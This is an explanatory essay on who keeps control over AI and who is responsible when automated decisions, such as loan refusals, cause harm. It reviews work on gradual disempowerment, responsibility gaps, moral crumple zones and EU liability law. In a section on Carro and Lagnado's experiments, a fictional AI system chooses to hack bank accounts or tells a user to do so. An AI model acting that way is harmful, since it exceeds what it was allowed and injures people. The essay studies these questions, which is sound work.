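Opposition is one of several things that can slow AI down. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) regard AI as transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they argue that how fast people and organisations change will limit its effects on society more than its abilities will. Narayanan and Kapoor laid the groundwork for this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), where they compared AI to electricity and the internet.

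Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Some people expect superintelligent AI to cure nearly all diseases within a few years. Sceptics reply that AI may find new drugs quickly, but clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials are an obstacle, but think the sceptics should also ask whether testing could become faster, for example through computer simulation, and how regulators would have to change. They criticise both people who treat existing institutions as fixed and people who expect AI to sweep them aside.

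This argument is mainly about speed, but it has a consequence for control. If a bank needs two years to replace its lending process, its risk department, regulator, staff and customers have two years to object. People keep control because somebody can refuse or ask for changes at many points.

Slowness doesn't guarantee this, however. Polish job centres kept their clerks for years, but the clerks hardly ever overruled the program. Organisations can also be slow to correct mistakes, as the delay to the EU's oversight rules shows. And some of the obstacles that Kapoor and colleagues would like to remove let people say no. For example, they criticise resistance to self-driving cars because they consider the cars safer than human drivers, but that resistance is also a way for the public to use its control. Reformers therefore have to distinguish delays that protect people from those that only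 waste time.

Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence against the risks of AI. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want society to rely only on making each model safe. Resilience also helps people keep control. A bank that can still assess loans without its AI agent can switch the agent off, so it doesn't have to accept whatever terms the supplier offers.

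### What a single complaint can't change

A right to contest decisions would help someone like Catherine Taylor much more than people in a town where every lender had adopted the same scoring system. Each of them could have her score checked, but the right would not let her ask why lenders no longer offer small loans to people with irregular wages. That change would affect everyone's options, even if no individual score or decision were wrong.

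If companies hold the power to set people's options, competition law can take some of it away, but how much depends on the remedy. Allcott and colleagues estimate that asking new users of Google's Chrome browser to choose a search engine would raise Bing's share by only 1.3 percentage points, since most have never tried it. They estimate that giving everyone Bing first, then asking them to choose once they have tried it, would cut Google's share by 15 percentage points and leave users about as well off as before.

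If nobody holds the power, breaking up a company won't return it to people, because the smaller companies would compete just as hard. Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight of critical decisions and limiting what AI systems may own. They expect these limits to be stopgaps, because they reduce profits, which creates a reason to evade them, and because a country that acted alone could fall behind. They also want faster and more representative democratic processes, and AI delegates that could argue for people's interests.

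People can also bargain over a system collectively, and German works councils have the strongest legal powers to do so. Employees elect these councils, and a company needs their agreement, or a ruling from a conciliation board, before it introduces technology that can monitor staff. In 2017 Germany's Federal Labour Court upheld a works council's challenge to software that continuously measured the workloads of an insurance company's claims handlers. A conciliation board had approved the software, but the court held that such constant monitoring violated the employees' rights. The ruling covered all of them, including those who would have been too afraid to complain.

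A works council has power only over technology that meets the legal definition of monitoring. In 2024 a Hamburg labour court refused to let one block the use of ChatGPT, because employees used their own accounts and the employer couldn't see what they did. Works councils also represent only staff. One at the bank could stop managers from timing the clerk's work on each file, but the loan applicant would have no vote.

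A data trust could represent her instead. Members let a trustee manage their data, and the trustee has a duty to act in their interests. The forty refused applicants who found a pattern by postcode could give a trustee their scores and let it negotiate with the lenders. Most data trusts have been pilots, and there is little evidence that one has changed a powerful company's system. A scoring company gets much of its data from banks and telephone companies, so the applicants' trustee might have no data to withhold from it.

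Citizens' assemblies can influence the options open to everyone, because they advise the people who make the rules. In 2024 Taiwan's digital ministry invited people by text message to discuss false information and online fraud, and about 450 of them did so in small online groups. They supported making platforms verify advertisers' identities. A few months later, Taiwan's parliament passed a law that requires large platforms to do so. Fake celebrity endorsements had already made fraud a political issue, so the assembly may only have hastened the law. The government also chose the question and could have ignored the answer. But the law changed how the platforms worked for everyone, which a fraud victim could not have done by contesting one advertisement.

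### Which humans keep control?

Politicians who promise that humans will stay in control usually mean collective control. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Andy Burnham told a committee of British MPs on 30 November that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He was worried about AI that improves itself without human direction. He wants governments to agree that AI should do "what we want", that people should be able to step in when it goes wrong, that developers should report risks and incidents, and that independent experts should check their work. He also said "elected governments serving the public" must shape AI's future.

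An earlier prime minister used "we" in much the same way in June, asking in the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech at London Tech Week 2026* whether "we shape this change" or let it shape us. One danger raised in the speech was that wealth and power might end up in fewer hands.

Burnham's proposals would help against secretive companies, because they require disclosure and outside checks. They would do less about gradual disempowerment, in which every AI system may do what its owner wants while elected governments come to need their voters less. They also don't mention people who want to challenge a decision about their loan, so a government could carry out all the proposals without giving those people any more control.

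### What would show who is in control

The most useful evidence would come from attempts to change a system. Suppose a bank's customers ask it to bring back human lending decisions. If they fail, but the managers could make the change whenever they liked, the managers have control. If the managers also want the change but can't make it because the bank would lose its business to a rival, gradual disempowerment describes the situation better. If customers, staff or voters succeed in getting the change and the bank survives, people still have control.

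| Where control goes | What would support this account | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| To companies and states | Changing an assistant's default moves many users' choices in the direction its owner wants | Owners often fail to get the results they want from their own systems |
| To nobody | Leaders who want to keep people in decisions give up under competition, and public services worsen as taxes on wages shrink | Rival companies or states agree on limits and keep to them |
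| It stays with people | Organisations take years to adopt new AI, and people use the time to change or reject it | Organisations adopt quickly, or keep people in posts where they change nothing |

Some existing cases support the last account. Residents of Flint got officials to drop their pipe-finding tool, and the Polish government abandoned its job-centre program. But neither a city's water department nor a national job service has a competitor that can take over its work. A bank that gave up its AI agent would be a harder test, because it could lose business to other banks.

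Kulveit and colleagues want governments to track AI's share of the economy and the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make. Both figures could rise if a few owners were gaining control, but also if everyone, including the owners, was losing it. To find out which was happening, researchers would also have to ask the owners what they had wanted and check whether they got it.

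## Who is responsible when a decision is shared

Owners who can't make their systems do what they want have a ready defence when those systems do harm, which is that they neither wanted nor foresaw it. If a bank wrongly refuses a woman a loan because of a scoring model, both the bank and the scoring company could say this.

### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that this defence is sometimes justified. He starts from the common view that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. The maker of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator through the manual. The operator is then responsible for the results, unless the machine doesn't work as the manual describes, in which case the maker is responsible.

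Neither the manufacturer nor the operator has enough control over a machine that changes its own rules as it works. Matthias imagines an office lift that learns traffic patterns by trial and error. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he or she misses a meeting, at great cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had been adjusting itself to the building. It also could not have removed such mistakes beforehand, because the lift learns by making them. Matthias concludes that nobody can fairly take the blame. A responsibility gap, in this sense, is a harm for which nobody meets the usual conditions of blame, because nobody foresaw or controlled what the system did.

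Both sides of the dispute over agency can use this argument. Someone who agrees with Krieger that individual agency is a myth can say that the search for a culprit fails because no individual acted. Defenders of the individual argue instead that if agency belongs to the whole arrangement, everyone in it can blame the arrangement, and the most powerful members have the most to gain from doing so. Timaite and Castelle warn of this when companies blame their models.

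The gap is narrower than either side needs, because people can control whether to take a risk without controlling how it turns out. Matthias grants that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings. But he seems too quick to dismiss statistics about how well lifts usually perform on the grounds that they don't guarantee a particular lift will make no errors. A bank that knows its model wrongly refuses three good customers in a hundred has chosen to accept those refusals, even if it can't tell who the three will be.

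### Ten careful contributors

Responsibility can also be hard to assign when no machine learning is involved. Suppose ten parties contribute to a loan decision, including a telephone company that reports unpaid bills, a firm that matches records to names, the people who build and test the scoring model, the bank's managers and the clerk. Each works carefully, but each independently adds a 1 percent chance that the bank will refuse a good applicant.

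The chance that all ten get it right is 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 90.4 percent. The bank would therefore wrongly refuse about 9.6 percent of good applicants, or about 96 out of 1,000, even though no one was careless.

In about 91 of those 96 cases, exactly one contributor made a mistake, so an investigator could often find the cause. But finding the cause would not show that anyone deserved blame, because even a careful contributor makes such a mistake once in a hundred applications. It would also do little for future applicants, because the rate of wrongful refusals would fall only to 8.6 percent if one contributor became perfect. If all ten halved their error rates, it would fall to 4.9 percent, and a single reviewer who caught half of the wrongful refusals would reduce it slightly more than that.

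Real mistakes are often connected. A wrong address might cause trouble for the same woman at several stages. The bank would then wrongly refuse fewer people than if the mistakes were independent, but the same people might have trouble wherever they applied.

Floridi (2012), in *Distributed Morality in an Information Society*, uses the term "distributed morality" for cases in which actions too small to matter morally on their own add up to significant good or harm. One of his examples is a British bank's credit card that sent 25 pence to a charity for every £100 a customer spent. No single purchase made a noticeable difference, but the Oxfam cards raised £3 million between 1994 and 2007. He recommends arranging institutions and technology so that small good actions add up and small harmful ones don't. In lending, that could mean a check between stages that stops one faulty record from leading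 to a refusal.

### Responsible without being at fault

Floridi (2016), in *Faultless responsibility*, considers who should answer for harms that nobody intended. He points out that if Alice means to do one thing and Bob another, and their actions together cause a third, it doesn't follow that either meant to cause it. People who look only for bad intentions will therefore find nobody responsible.

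Floridi proposes starting from the harm. We identify everyone whose actions helped to cause it and, by default, hold each of them fully responsible, whatever they intended. They must then change what they do until the results are acceptable. Anyone who can show that she was not involved is excused. Everyone must know the rule in advance, because Floridi wants people to restrain themselves and each other before any harm occurs. He draws on strict liability, the legal rule that makes some people pay for damage even if they were not negligent.

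Two Dutch cases show when the default should hold. Dutch traffic rules let two cyclists ride side by side, but not three. In 1948 the Dutch Supreme Court held all three cyclists riding abreast responsible, because each could easily have fixed the problem. In a 1931 case, a fourth boat had moored beside three others on a river where the limit was three. The court held only the fourth responsible, because the others would have found it much harder to fix the problem.

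In the loan case, the difference between these rulings matters more than the default. The bank's managers resemble the cyclists, since they could change the threshold or pay for a reviewer. A clerk who can't release the money because the software blocks it is more like the owner of a boat that was already moored. Floridi suggests that responsibility could be proportional to a person's ability to prevent the harm, which would reflect this difference. He also notes that a successful executive can challenge a boss more easily than a young employee can.

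Floridi compares his proposal to backpropagation, a method for training neural networks, and the comparison supports making responsibility proportional. Backpropagation calculates how much changing each connection would reduce an error, then adjusts the connections accordingly, so some change more than others.

One objection is that it is unfair to hold people responsible for what they could not have prevented. Floridi accepts that this will sometimes happen and calls such cases tragic. He also admits that his rule could make people too cautious. A telephone company that was fully responsible for every wrongful refusal might stop sharing its records, including those that help people get loans. He suggests using incentives to encourage reasonable risks, much as companies use insurance.

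Under Floridi's proposal, the refused applicant can identify people who must put things right, but not anyone who did wrong. That may be enough if she wants the loan, but it isn't if she wants someone to admit to treating her badly.

### Blame for the nearest person

In practice, blame for a failure often falls on one person instead of everyone who contributed. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a system she had limited control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and ran it.

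Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing into the reactor, when there was too little. No instrument in the control room directly showed the water level. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with a pipe that later contributed to the accident, but chose not to stop the reactor. Newspapers nevertheless reported the accident mainly as human error.

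Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) gives Air France Flight 447 as the clearest example. The plane crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 while flying from Brazil to France, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot switched itself off. One of the pilots pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift, and the plane fell for more than three minutes. A stall warning sounded, but stopped when the measured speed became so low that the computer rejected it as invalid. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed readings became valid and the warning started again.

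The crew were in almost the opposite position to the MD-80 pilots Hutchins observed, who could check each instrument against another and against a card. Oliver, Calvard and Potočnik (2017), in *The limits of almost totally safe systems*, use the crash to warn that people are building systems their operators can't understand.

But the pilots did have control in one sense, because they could have saved the plane by keeping the nose down. They didn't understand what was happening. By Matthias's standard this reduces their responsibility, since responsibility requires knowing the relevant facts as well as having a choice. The clerk may be a better example of a moral crumple zone. If her manager reverses every exception she makes, she could understand the application perfectly and still be unable to help.

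Elish acknowledges that the workers at Three Mile Island made the accident worse, and she does not claim that operators are blameless. Her cases show that blame can fall on operators, but two famous accidents are not enough to establish how often this happens. The cases also suggest that investigators of other failures should identify the person who acted last, then ask who chose that person's instruments, workload and options.

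### People who can change the system

In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, Nyholm (2017) thinks that people who worry about a responsibility gap usually exaggerate how independent machines are. He accepts that a self-driving car has fairly sophisticated agency, since it pursues a goal, responds to its surroundings and follows rules. But people start it, supervise it and can stop or update it. He therefore sees the car's driving as a collaboration in which people have authority over the machine, and he looks for responsibility among those people.

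He also denies that unpredictability by itself removes responsibility. If someone knowingly uses a dangerous device that behaves at random, we can hold her responsible for the harm it does, even though she could not have predicted it. Matthias would have to explain why a machine that learns gives its user a better excuse than one that behaves at random.

Nyholm describes two crashes from 2016. When one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus, the company said it bore "some responsibility". When a Tesla on autopilot hit a truck and its driver died, Tesla said the customer was "always in control and responsible". Both companies promised to improve their systems. By promising this, Tesla showed that it could change how its cars behaved, which the driver could not. Elish's idea helps explain what is wrong with Tesla's statement, which puts all the responsibility on the person nearest to the crash.

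In the loan example, the people who can change the system are the managers who set the threshold and the scoring company that can retrain the model. Nyholm's argument places most of the responsibility with them, however little they knew about the applicant. The argument is less helpful when nobody can realistically change the system. A manager who would lose customers to a rival by bringing back human decisions has an excuse, though a weaker one than the clerk's. But a company that releases an AI agent that is too fast or too complicated for anyone to supervise can't use that as an excuse, because it chose to release the agent.

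Some philosophers doubt that a machine can really collaborate with anyone. They would say that a person who uses an automated system is responsible for it in the same way as for any other tool. The disagreement makes little difference to the applicant, since both accounts hold the people in charge responsible.

### A child, a wristband and a clinic

Some theorists who think agency is shared reject the search for responsible people. In *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, Kropp and Renner (2026) argue that we can't assign responsibility to separate actors, human or digital, because it arises from the relations between them. They develop the argument through a case based on two research projects.

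A boy, here called Noah, began washing his hands carefully during the COVID-19 pandemic. Over several years the habit became a compulsion that damaged his skin and dominated his family's life. His therapists see him for 45 minutes a week. Between sessions, a wristband could measure his heart rate and skin conductance and gently signal when his stress rises, so he can use what he learned in therapy before the urge to wash becomes too strong to resist.

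Kropp and Renner call the result co-agency. Noah acts partly by compulsion and partly by choice, and the wristband may follow fixed rules or adjust its own thresholds. The wristband is meant to restore his ability to decide, but he could come to depend on it. If it gives a false signal, the cause could be the sensor, the data, its calibration or the theory of stress behind it. His therapists understand only part of this, and the wristband can't detect its own faults.

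Kropp and Renner admit that therapists, technicians and parents in such an arrangement may each assume that someone else is responsible, and they offer seven guidelines to address this danger. For example, designers should keep the system open to revision, developers should keep checking its data and models, and therapists should be able to judge a patient's progress with and without the sensor readings.

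These guidelines are sensible, but they set out tasks for particular people, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that responsibility can't belong to separate actors. Kropp and Renner come close to resolving this when they observe that certain actors authorise introducing AI, and that "none of those actors is AI itself". A clinic could record who approved the wristband, who checks its readings and who can withdraw it. Noah's parents would then know whom to ask, even if his progress depended on everyone involved.

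### How people assign blame

Ordinary people's judgments matter too, because courts often rely on common sense about what caused a harm. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments with nearly 700 people in Britain and the United States. Participants read about an AI system that hacked bank accounts after a conversation with a user, Henry Brown. They rated how far each party had caused the losses, how much it was to blame and how well it could have foreseen them, all on scales from 0 to 100. They also judged how likely the losses would have been without each party's contribution.

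In the second experiment, about 160 people read one of three versions of the story, which differed in how much the AI decided for itself.

| What the AI decided | Cause: user | Cause: AI | Blame: user | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: Brown told it to get money by hacking accounts | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| The method: Brown asked only for money | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| The goal and the method | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

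Participants held Brown mainly responsible when he chose the crime, and the AI when the AI chose it. Whether the AI also chose the goal made no significant difference. Participants still gave Brown about 50 points of blame when he had only asked for money, so they did not treat blame as a fixed amount to divide between him and the AI.

The third experiment reversed the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and Brown did the hacking. Participants now blamed Brown more than the AI, even when the AI had told him to hack the bank. When the AI had only told him to make money, they gave him 94 points of blame and the AI 26. Participants seem to expect a person, unlike an AI, to refuse an instruction or to choose a lawful way of carrying it out.

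The fourth experiment added the AI's developer. In one version, the developer knew from its tests that the AI could help attack banks but released it anyway. Participants rated the developer's causal role at 78, not significantly below the 86 they gave Brown, who had ordered the crime. In the other version, Brown asked only for money and the developer had skipped proper security tests. Participants considered the developer about as much a cause as the AI, and they rated Brown at 38, compared with 51 when the story did not mention a developer. His rating fell even though the new story added that he had gone shopping and left the AI unsupervised.

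In the fifth experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When Brown had asked only for money, this description reduced his blame from 50 to 28, although he had done the same thing. When he had ordered the hacking, it made little difference. A company that describes its system as many separate components might therefore make its users seem less responsible. It might also make its own managers seem less responsible, though the experiment did not test this.

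Carro and Lagnado say their results count against the responsibility gap, because participants still held humans responsible when the AI chose the crime. But Matthias asked whether anyone deserves blame, and Elish's cases suggest that people can blame someone who doesn't. The developer in these stories had also ignored or skipped safety tests, so it was at fault by ordinary standards. To test the gap, researchers would need a story in which everyone took proper care. The experiments also used a single fictional crime, and people might judge a refused loan differently.

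### Three ways to make someone pay

The law can make someone pay for a harm without first deciding who deserves blame. This lets Anna Beckers and Gunther Teubner, in *Three Liability Regimes for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), accept much of what theorists say about distributed agency, including Latour's idea of composite actors, and still argue that the people and companies behind a system should pay. They distinguish three situations, each with its own liability rule.

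The first is an autonomous assistant, such as an AI agent that handles a bank's loans. Beckers and Teubner would make the bank liable for the agent's wrongful decisions, much as an employer is liable for an employee's. The law would recognise that the agent had made a decision, but only as the bank's representative. The agent would not become a legal person with its own money, so the bank could not avoid liability by blaming it. A loan applicant would have to show that the decision was wrongful, but not that anyone at the bank had been careless.

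Their second situation is an association in which people and software work together so closely that nobody can separate their contributions. A clerk and an AI system might take turns revising the system's assessment until the refusal can't be attributed to either. The law would treat the association as a single enterprise, which is the closest the law comes to Latour's citizen-gun, but the businesses behind it would be liable, not the software.

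In the third case, many systems affect one another and nobody can trace the harm to any of them. If one bank refuses a woman a loan, her credit score might fall, which leads a second bank to refuse her and lowers the score again. Beckers and Teubner propose that the industry pay into a fund to compensate the victims.

Under each rule, victims have to prove less than they usually do, when they must identify someone who was careless. The fund is also the weakest deterrent, since a company that causes more harm than its competitors may pay little extra. Defendants would therefore have a reason to argue that their systems were too interconnected for anyone to trace the harm. A court could reduce this risk by requiring companies to keep records and refusing to let them benefit from failing to do so.

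### The EU's new rules on defective products

In a more limited step, the European Union revised its product liability directive in 2024. The directive makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were not negligent. Lawyers disagreed about whether the original 1985 version covered software. The new version expressly covers software, including AI systems, whether people install it or use it over the internet. It exempts free and open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity.

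The revision weakens Matthias's excuse for the lift's manufacturer. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after the sale when they decide whether it is defective. A manufacturer can also be liable for defects that arise later because of software under its control, including updates, or because it failed to provide security updates. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them, which resembles Floridi's default.

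Victims will also find it easier to prove their case. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely.

A claim under the directive still requires a defect, and a carefully made product can make mistakes without being defective. The directive also covers only certain kinds of damage, mainly death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. If a software fault in Noah's wristband injured him, his family could have a claim. The applicant who was refused a loan could not claim for losing it, because the directive doesn't cover purely financial loss, or discrimination by itself. Matthias's executive could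 not claim for the missed meeting either.

In early December 2026, the EU's 1985 product liability rules still apply. Member states have until 9 December to put the revised directive into national law, and it covers only products that companies place on the market or put into service after that date. Older products remain under the 1985 rules unless they are substantially modified, for example by an update or continued learning. The European Commission also proposed a separate directive to help people harmed by AI prove that someone was at fault, but withdrew it in 2025.

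The applicant's best route to compensation under EU law may be the GDPR. Article 82 entitles her to compensation if a company caused her financial or other harm by breaking the regulation's rules. When several companies share responsibility for the same unlawful processing, she can claim the whole amount from any one of them, and the company that pays can recover the others' shares. A company avoids liability only if it proves that it was in no way responsible. Once the bank or the scoring company had paid her, the two could argue about who made the decision.
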